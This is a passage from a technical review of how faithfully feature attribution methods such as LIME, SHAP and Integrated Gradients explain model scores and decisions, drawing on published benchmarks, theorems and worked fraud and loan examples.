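However, the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that relies on one feature when a second would have served equally well. After the tester removes the first, the retrained model uses the second and stays just as accurate, so ROAR wrongly rejects the attribution. The same would happen with the second fraud model above, which uses $a$ and ignores $b$.

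ROAR also evaluates an overall ranking, so it cannot show whether the list beside a particular payment is right. Even for overall rankings, it may have little power. Katakam used it to compare five attribution methods on public data about incomes and credit card defaults, removing up to half of the features. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. LIME came third on the income data and first on the credit data. The areas for the income data correspond to an average accuracy of about 79 to 80 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the original model, so removing features lowered accuracy too little for the test to do much to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

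### An audit based on the rules of network traffic

Another approach keeps the original model and restricts the inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that score network traffic for signs of attack. Traffic records obey rules that a program can check. Durations cannot be negative, and flags that exist only in TCP, a common internet protocol, must be zero for other protocols. A maximum cannot be smaller than a mean, and a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

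Attribution methods can break these rules as easily as the tests can, because they also run the model on altered inputs. For example, Integrated Gradients follows a path from an all-zero baseline to the input. If the input is a TCP connection, the field that marks the protocol as TCP equals one half at the midpoint of that path. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call a method domain-blind if the model's response to a rule-breaking input can change the explanation.

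Their main theorem covers methods that avoid this. If a method, for a given case and random seed, runs the model only on inputs that obey the rules, then any two models that respond identically to all such inputs receive identical attributions. The proof follows the method one step at a time. The first input is the same for both models and obeys the rules, so both respond alike. Each later input depends only on the responses so far, so it is also the same for both. Conversely, if a response to a rule-breaking input affects the result, two models that agree on every valid input can receive different attributions. The three fraud models illustrate this, with "$a$ and $b$ occur together" as the rule.

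The same result applies to faithfulness tests. For methods that use gradients, the models must have the same gradients as well as the same scores. For example, the functions $f(u,v)=0$ and $g(u,v)=v$ are equal wherever $v=0$ but have different gradients there. The theorem guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since a method that ignored the model and generated random numbers from the seed would satisfy it.

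El-Mahmoud and colleagues used four public data sets of network traffic and three families of classifier: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence. They compared standard LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with protocol-aware versions, but used Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT only on the neural network. Protocol-aware LIME draws a protocol, then draws categorical features from training records with that protocol and adds noise to numerical features. A repair routine then corrects any values that break the rules. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT replace the all-zero baseline with a real training record close to the decision threshold.

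To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the top-ranked features with their means and correlated the size of the attributions with the fall in the score. To measure repeatability, they ran each method several times and calculated the overlap between the sets of top features, where 1 means the same set every time. The table gives all 12 results for LIME, with the standard version before each arrow and the protocol-aware version after it.

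| Classifier | Data set | Faithfulness | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.52 |
| Neural network | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
| Neural network | UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 1.00 → 0.48 |
| Neural network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 1.00 → 0.39 |
| Random forest | NSL-KDD | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.23 → 0.74 |
| Random forest | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
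| Random forest | UNSW-NB15 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 1.00 → 0.69 |
| Random forest | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
| XGBoost | NSL-KDD | 0.14 → 0.38 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| XGBoost | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| XGBoost | UNSW-NB15 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| XGBoost | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.31 → −0.07 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

The faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. When the neural network results were averaged over the four data sets, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also swapped second and third place, while SHAP stayed first and LIME last. The standard versions gave averages of 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for Integrated Gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. The protocol-aware versions gave 0.62 for SHAP, 0.54 for DeepLIFT, 0.43 for Integrated Gradients and −0.07 for LIME.

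In six settings, standard LIME had perfect repeatability, while the protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575. An analyst who saw the same top features on every run of standard LIME might have taken this as a sign of reliability. In the other six settings, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.31 for standard LIME. Its average was therefore about the same in both groups, while standard LIME's repeatability ranged from 0.15 to 1.

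These results show that LIME's output depends heavily on how it generates its altered copies. They do not show that impossible inputs caused the difference, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and added the repair routine at the same time. They also did not count how many of the standard copies broke a rule. Their faithfulness test uses mean replacement, which they acknowledge can itself break the rules. A negative correlation for protocol-aware LIME might therefore mean either that its attributions are poor or that impossible records distorted the test result.

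A record can also pass every rule check and still be unrealistic, because it combines values that never occur together or that no real sequence of packets could produce. The researchers treat these as separate conditions and leave them for later work. The extra checking also makes the method slower, with protocol-aware LIME taking about 1.7 seconds per explanation, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the standard version.

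### Two replacements for the same words

Text has no comparable list of rules, so *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) runs each test in two ways. Both keep the 20 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest attributions. One deletes the rest. The other, called retrieval infill, replaces the rest with tokens from other texts in the data set, after filtering out tokens that would give away the answer. *ICE* then measures how much of the original prediction remains, on a scale where 0 is the score for an empty text and 1 is the original score.

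In one of their examples, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text a score of 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)=0.79$ of the prediction. Replacing the other words with random ones instead gives a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39.

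Basu and Chakraborty judge these values by comparing them with those for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They report a win rate, the share of random sets that the attribution beats. In the example, the win rate is 92 percent under deletion and 68 percent under infill. They count anything above 55 percent as at least weak evidence of faithfulness, and anything below 50 percent as worse than random.

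They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English data sets. For attributions based on attention weights, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55 percent threshold in five of 28 cases. Four fell below it and one rose above it. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3 to 91.8 percent. Deleting most of a long review badly damages the text, which may explain the lower figure. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, the two replacements gave almost the same result (77.3 and 77.5 percent), which is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

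Comparing against the random sets also revealed failures that are not visible in a raw score. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, data set and attribution method did worse than random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which in some cases ranked the word "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50 percent, close to chance, so the count needs some caution.

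Basu and Chakraborty found a similar problem when they removed whole steps from the written reasoning of larger models. In one case, the removal test of DeYoung and colleagues gave an apparently excellent comprehensiveness of 0.95 because removing almost any step damaged the answer. The selected steps beat random ones only 19 percent of the time.

Neither deletion nor infill is neutral, because deletion produces broken text and infill can introduce words that point towards a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting results from both and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the attribution. They prefer this to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the model to handle altered inputs. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity evaluates a changed model, but someone auditing a deployed system needs to know about the model in use.

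They also checked whether faithful attributions were more plausible to people. They measured plausibility by the overlap between the top tokens and the words that human annotators had marked as the grounds for the answer, and did not collect ratings. For each of three models on the sentence task, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the test could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak relationship is possible. Still, the result gives no support for using agreement with people as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

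### Tests with a known answer

Cases where the correct attribution is known would help when two tests disagree. Zhou and colleagues create them by altering natural photographs. They begin with pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse and assign each photograph one of two labels at random, so the birds no longer predict the label. They add a watermark, blur or other change to the photographs with one of the labels. A model that predicts the new labels accurately must be using the change, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the altered region.

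Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models this way, and 70 percent reached a test accuracy above 95 percent. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent. The region covered 40 percent of the image on average, so random attribution would have scored about 40 percent. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. Because a model can use either, Zhou and colleagues counted the place where a watermark could have been as part of the correct answer.

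Random labels matter because a model can be accurate without using a planted feature as the designers intended. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and assumed that models would rely on the background. They found that a model trained on it could be accurate using the background, the animal or both, so the benchmark had no basis for treating the background as the correct answer. Similarly, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 percent training accuracy while ignoring the central ones.

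Katakam's synthetic benchmark is open to the same objection because it takes the correct attributions from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. Katakam leaves out misclassified cases because the network may have used other features there, but a correct prediction does not prove that it used the intended ones. Random labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. With random labels, we know that a model used something in the altered region, but it might have relied on one corner of the watermark.

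Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by building the network themselves. Their images contain coloured patches on a plain background, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. They set the weights by hand so that the network detects each colour and counts its pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in scale to a small trained image classifier.

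One test scored attributions on how well they matched the relevant pixels and failed any method below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, a very dark grey. Whether LIME passed depended on which software divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the score with those that lowered it. On a display like the fraud analysts', the same error would swap red and green entries. A pass is weak evidence because the method might still fail on other networks, but a failure disproves any claim that it works on all networks of this kind.

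Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to measure the harm done by unfamiliar inputs. They made a second version that behaves identically on normal images but reacts unpredictably to any colour outside the design. They ranked the attribution methods with three common tests and correlated each ranking with the one based on the known answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match.

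| Test | Normal network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate, and insertion became almost useless, perhaps because it starts from an empty image. The size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues designed the unpredictable reaction, so these figures cannot be used to predict the error for a trained model. But the comparison isolates the cause, which the network traffic audit could not do, because the two versions differed only in their reaction to unfamiliar colours.

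*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends hand-built models to tabular data. Its tests are based on unit tests in software engineering, each of which checks one small behaviour. One model adds up weighted features. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, and in a third, the weight of one feature depends on another. The table shows the average squared error for five methods, where 0 is perfect.

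| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method did well on the weighted sum, but no method was best on all four models. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did poorly on cancellation because it can push the gradients inside the network to zero, which gives both features no credit. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their errors differed greatly, so the name "SHAP" on a display is not enough to tell how accurate the numbers are.

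The benchmark also exposed a fault in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library. In one model, some features add the same amount to every class, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this model. It applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the original method applies it to the raw outputs used to calculate them. When Lee and colleagues followed the original method, the error fell to zero. On a trained network, where the correct attributions are not known, such a mistake could easily be mistaken for an ordinary disagreement between methods.

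Even when we know exactly how a model works, there can be more than one way to divide credit among its features. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, for example, divide the score of the two-input minimum discussed earlier differently. Lee and colleagues derive most of their correct answers by replacing features with a reference value, usually 0, which favours methods that use the same reference. A known-answer test can therefore show that a method credits an irrelevant feature, but its results for features that act together depend on how its designers chose to divide the credit.

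### Scoring the tests themselves

Researchers have also tried to rate the tests on ordinary trained models. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, were prompted by contradictions such as one from a film review, where LIME ranked first of four methods on one test and last on another. They proposed a score called diagnosticity, the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

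$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that explanation $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that test $F$ rates $u$ higher. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired an explanation from a standard method with a list of random numbers and assumed that the explanation was more faithful. They used 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text data sets and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives the average percentages from their paper, published at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

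| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity (adding words from least to most important) | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation (removing one word at a time) | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best overall and needed fewer runs of the model than the correlation-based tests, but they still failed to score the real method above random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs. The test in the last row gives only a yes or no, and removing one word rarely flips a decision. Most pairs therefore probably tied, and a tie counts as a failure, which would explain why the test scored far below guessing.

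These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and it is easy to tell a real method from random numbers. A test that can do so may still be unable to choose between SHAP and LIME.

The assumption that real methods beat random numbers is also doubtful, because 18 combinations in Basu and Chakraborty's study did worse than random. But this finding can't prove the assumption wrong, because it came from a deletion test, the kind of test being questioned. Basu and Chakraborty also cite a 2025 study in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava concluded that no single metric works across all tasks.

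### Correlated features and retrained models

Better tests cannot remove one source of disagreement. When features are strongly correlated, retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change which of them it relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under these conditions no ranking of features can have all three of the following properties:

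- It is faithful, meaning that it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every model that the training process can produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features and allows no ties.

The proof needs one condition, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, training must be able to produce one model that gives the first feature more importance and another that gives the second more. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They also checked the proof by computer with the Lean proof assistant.

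Correlation alone does not guarantee the condition, because if one feature always predicts better than the other, every retrained model may rank them the same way. Caraker and colleagues show that the condition holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training process is random and treats them alike. For such a pair, two retrained models rank the features in opposite orders half the time. The result does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training process is inherently biased toward one feature. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

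The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance, such as the average size of its SHAP values over many cases, not the list for a single case. It allows a complete ranking to be faithful to one model, but a problem arises when an organisation retrains its model and expects the ranking to stay the same, as it might for the engine life predictor whose attributions differed between two training runs.

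Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values and reports a tie where the data cannot separate two features. They report that fewer than 1 percent of rankings flip with at least 25 models. The averaged ranking describes what the training process tends to produce, but an operator acts on the score of one deployed model. In the fraud example, a model that uses only $a$ gives it a contribution of 0.7, and a model that uses only $b$ gives $b$ the same. Averaging equal numbers of the two models gives each sign a stable value of 0.35, although neither model gives either sign that value.

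## Why explaining a score is not explaining a decision

Faithfulness tests compare an attribution with the model's score, but an operator usually has to act on, check or justify a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that even an accurate account of the score can fail to explain the decision. A feature with a large attribution may have no effect on the decision. When a feature does affect the decision, its attribution does not show whether changing that feature alone would change the decision, or which other features would also have to change.

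### One score and several thresholds

An invented fraud model adds points for three warning signs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$\text{score}=200+400a+150b+60c$$

A payment with all three signs scores 810. The system holds any payment that scores at or above a threshold and releases the rest. Because the model only adds up points for each sign, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute 400 points to $a$, 150 to $b$ and 60 to $c$. Removing any combination of signs lowers the score by exactly the sum of their attributions, so no faithfulness test based on such removals could find an error in them.

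The merchant can move the threshold without changing any attribution, because the threshold is not part of the score. Removing $a$ lowers the score to 410, removing $b$ to 660, removing $c$ to 750, and removing $b$ and $c$ together to 600.

| Threshold | Attributions to $a$, $b$, $c$ | Smallest sets whose removal releases the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400, 150, 60 | $\{a\}$ |
| 640 | 400, 150, 60 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
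| 700 | 400, 150, 60 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ |

If an analyst finds that sign $b$ was a recording error, correcting it releases the payment at a threshold of 700 but not at 640 or 500. Sign $c$ affects the decision only at 640, and only together with $b$.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues call each set in the last column a counterfactual explanation. Write $C(x)$ for the decision on case $x$, and $x_{\setminus E}$ for the case with the features in $E$ set to their replacement values. Then $E$ is a counterfactual explanation if

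$$C(x_{\setminus E})\neq C(x)\quad\text{and}\quad C(x_{\setminus E'})=C(x)\ \text{ for every proper subset } E'\subset E.$$

The first condition requires the set to change the decision. The second requires the set to be irreducible, meaning that every feature in it is needed for that change. At a threshold of 700, $\{b,c\}$ meets the first condition but not the second, because removing $b$ alone is enough. A decision can have several counterfactual explanations or none. These explanations describe only what drives the system, so a set whose removal would release a payment is not evidence of whether the cardholder placed the order.

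In this example, an analyst who knows the threshold could work out the sets from the attributions. At 640 the score is 170 points above the threshold, and $b$ and $c$ together contribute 210. The arithmetic breaks down when features interact, as in an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues:

$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest attribution but can never affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those alone brings the score to at least 1. The only counterfactual explanation is $\{A_1,A_2\}$. Subtracting the attributions of those two features from 22 leaves 10, but the actual score without them is 0.

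### Attributing the decision instead of the score

One possible repair is to code the decision as 1 or 0 and compute attributions for that number. The Shapley calculation allows this, because its value function, the $v$ whose choice Sarpong and Commey describe as open, can use the decision as well as the score. In the last example, the repair gives $A_1$ and $A_2$ ½ each and $A_3$ nothing, which correctly shows that $A_3$ is irrelevant. In the invented fraud model, the attributions now depend on the threshold:

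| Threshold | Attributions of the decision to $a$, $b$, $c$ | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | ½, ½, 0 | $\{a,b\}$ |
| 500 | 1, 0, 0 | $\{a\}$ |
| 640 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
| 700 | ½, ½, 0 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ |

This is an improvement, but the rows for 300 and 700 have the same attributions. At 300 an analyst would have to clear both $a$ and $b$ to release the payment, while at 700 clearing either would be enough. In the Shapley calculation, the hold is triggered at 300 by whichever of $a$ and $b$ is added first, and at 700 by whichever is added second. Each is added first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each gets the same attribution in both rows.

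A feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model in which removing any one of three features reverses the decision, yet the attributions are ½, ½ and 0. The third feature gets 0 because adding it switches the decision on in some orderings of the features and off in others, and these effects cancel.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) avoids this cancellation with a different value function. A set of features gets 1 if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature can never undo a guarantee, so no effect is negative. In the model with the hidden feature, all three features must be fixed to guarantee the decision, so each gets ⅓. However, the new value function still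 gives ½, ½ and 0 for both the 300 and 700 thresholds, so it does not distinguish between them.

Létoffé and colleagues consider ordinary SHAP values misleading, and one of their examples has two on-off features. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is −½ if $x_2=0$ and 1½ if $x_2=1$. For the case (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely, SHAP gives $x_1$ zero and $x_2$ ¼. Yet from (1, 1), $x_1$ is the only feature that changes the output when changed alone. The zero is still a correct average, because learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by ¼ and learning it second lowers the expected output by ¼. But the zero misleads a reader who takes it to mean that $x_1$ has no influence.

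They also compared the two kinds of ranking on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated. This fits the images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not the iris flower data, where it was 0.84. In practice, the choice of value function seems to matter much more for some data sets and models than for others.

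### Refused loans

In one of their three business case studies, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. They trained a logistic regression on 70 percent of the loans to predict default from 12 features, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23 percent. To remove a feature, they replaced its value with the feature's mean. They computed SHAP values for the decision, so the comparison includes the repair described above.

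SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals examined in detail, and the most important features were the same for Loan 1 and Loan 4. However, Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15, and the only one they shared was the loan amount by itself. Below-average income was enough to explain the refusal of Loan 4. For Loan 1, income appeared in five of the six explanations but never alone, so an average income would not have been enough for approval.

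The researchers then let only the loan amount and income of Loan 4 change. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both to reverse the refusal, but both SHAP values stayed at 0.5. The invented fraud model shows the same pattern at thresholds of 700 and 300.

Fifteen explanations are a lot for one refusal, and many are nearly duplicates. The data record an applicant's credit score as a range, with the lower and upper ends as separate features. Eleven of the 15 explanations combine one end of the range with one other feature. The ranges are only a few points wide, so raising the lower end alone to its mean would put it above the upper end, creating an impossible record like those that distort deletion tests.

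Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. If ten signs carry equal weight and removing any five reverses the decision, there are 252 irreducible sets. They suggest assigning a penalty to changing each feature and searching first for the sets with the lowest total penalty. For a heart attack warning, an infinite penalty on changing the patient's sex would steer the search towards habits the patient can change. This makes the list manageable, but whoever sets the penalties largely determines which reasons people see.

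The sets also depend on the replacement values. In a second version, the researchers replaced each feature with the value expected for an otherwise similar approved applicant, which they estimated by regression.

| | Loan 1, mean | Loan 1, expected value | Loan 4, mean | Loan 4, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount compared with replacement | $16,122 higher | $123 higher | $12,372 higher | $1 higher |
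| Income compared with replacement | $9,065 lower | $32,568 lower | $15,065 lower | $32,926 lower |
| Counterfactual explanations | 6 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

When applicants are compared with mean values, the loan amount alone explains either refusal. When they are compared with expected values, the loan amount no longer explains either one, because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, and low income becomes the only explanation for both. The model and the cut-off are the same in both cases. The researchers consider this flexibility useful, since an investor may want a comparison with the average borrower and an applicant may want one with similar people who got a loan. SHAP values also depend on the choice of comparison values.

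The decisions in this case study are simulated and the four loans are illustrations, so they cannot show how often the features with the highest attributions differ from those that would change a decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this more systematically by allowing only certain features of a case to change and searching for altered copies that would be classified differently. On public data about incomes and German credit applications, they found more such copies by changing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by changing any of the top three. This comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because there are more of them to change. Comparing single features avoids this problem. In hospital admissions data with over 200 features, changing the feature that LIME ranked third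 reversed more classifications than changing the one it ranked first.

In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to models that help geologists judge whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They measured a feature's necessity by how often changing it alone altered the classification. They measured its sufficiency by copying its value into cases with the opposite classification and counting how many switched. Sometimes the LIME or SHAP ranking of features matched neither measure.

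### What an attribution can reveal about nearby cases

An operator may also use an attribution to guess how the score would change if a feature were slightly different. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many methods this guess can be no better than chance. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. A linear method treats sums term by term, so if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution comes from its own function.

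The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the type of model is flexible enough for a model's behaviour near one case to vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The second is that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the operator is asking about.

An invented example with one feature, the payment amount, shows why the guess can fail. Half of past payments were for €20 and half for €100, and the analyst is looking at a €100 payment.

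| Amount | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 200 | 200 |
| €90 | 550 | 650 |
| €100 | 600 | 600 |
| €110 | 650 | 550 |

Both models' scores average 400 over past payments, so SHAP attributes +200 to the amount in both. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of €20 attributes +400 to it in both, so neither attribution can distinguish the two models. But a slightly larger payment raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. If the system holds payments that score 620 or more, model A would hold a payment of €110 and release one of €90, while model B would do the reverse.

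The general argument works the same way. Completeness ties the attribution to the gap between the score and the baseline score. Someone can leave a flexible model unchanged near the case and alter it elsewhere until the gap takes almost any value. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to guess whether the model has a certain local behaviour. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity its lowest chance of ruling the behaviour out in any model that lacks it. Then

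$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The result applies to recourse, where someone wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and to checks for whether a model relies on a feature that it should ignore.

This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it does not mean SHAP is wrong half the time about a particular trained model. It also does not apply if the operator knows the model is linear, because dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline then gives the feature's effect per unit at every input. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example, scoring payments of €90 and €110 would answer the question.

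The gradient gives the right direction for a very small change, though it is not a complete attribution. It may give the wrong direction for a change large enough to alter the decision. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, describe a detector that flags unusual values of $x$, with a score of $1/(1+e^{-x^2})$ and a threshold of 0.7. At $x=-0.5$ the score is about 0.56 and the gradient is negative. No single sign for the feature can describe the effect of raising $x$ from there, because raising it to 0 lowers the score to 0.50, while raising it to 1 increases the score to 0.73 and triggers the flag.

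Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction left possible. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. The same is true of an ordinary counterfactual example, an altered case that receives a different decision. It shows the decision for only one more case, and a sufficiently complex model could give a different decision for a nearly identical one.

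For complex models, a counterfactual example is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different decision, since every closer case must then get the original decision. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods do not provide this guarantee. The sets in the Lending Club study, which move features all the way to a replacement value, do not provide it either. They show that an average income would have reversed the refusal of Loan 4, but not how large a rise the applicant needed. Günther and colleagues still consider uninformative explanations useful as rough guides for debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

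### When the operator needs the score

Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that the designers of attribution methods did not intend them to explain decisions, and they object to using them for that purpose. Some operators, however, need to know what makes up a score. At a threshold of 500 in the first example, a payment with only sign $a$ scores 600, and its counterfactual explanation is $\{a\}$. The payment with all three signs scores 810 and has the same explanation. An analyst deciding which held payment to investigate first could not tell them apart from the sets alone, but the attributions show the extra 210 points from $b$ and $c$.

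The fraud analysts at the online merchant are in a similar position. When a payment scores 560, the system has already decided to send it for review, and the analyst has to decide whether to approve the order. Explaining why the payment went to review would not settle that. The two thresholds also complicate the counterfactual sets, because removing some features could take the score below 500, where the system approves the payment, and removing others could take it above 617, where the system declines it. The definition counts both as a change of decision, so a display would need to state which outcome each set leads to.

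An analyst weighing the evidence may find the attributions more useful, since they show what pushed the score up or down and can be compared with what the customer says. But if the customer gives an innocent explanation for one warning sign, the analyst can safely subtract its attribution from the score of 560 only if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which a random forest generally does not do. Running the model again with that feature corrected gives both the new score and the new decision.

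## Measuring how attributions relate to the decision boundary

A faithfulness test can take the decision into account by removing features in the order of their attributions until the decision changes. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith did this with the attention weights of text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). In most cases they had to remove a large part of the total attention before the decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) removes the words themselves and reports how often removing the top word flips the decision and what share of the words must be removed to flip it.

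For one case, write $C(x)$ for the decision, $L$ for the number of features and $x_{\setminus S_k}$ for the case without its $k$ top-ranked features. The share removed is

$$\mathrm{Flip}(x)=\min\left\{\frac{k}{L}\;:\;C(x_{\setminus S_k})\neq C(x)\right\}.$$

A low value is good because it means the features that keep the decision from changing are ranked highly. Chan and colleagues set the value to 1 if the decision never changes.

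### What a flip count depends on

In the additive fraud model discussed earlier, $200+400a+150b+60c$, this measure depends strongly on the threshold for holding a payment. The table compares the correct ranking with its reverse for the payment with all three warning signs, which scores 810.

| Threshold | Distance from the score | Share removed, ranking $a,b,c$ | Share removed, ranking $c,b,a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
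| 800 | 10 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 700 | 110 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| 500 | 310 | ⅓ | 1 |
| 250 | 560 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 660 | 1 (never flips) | 1 (never flips) |

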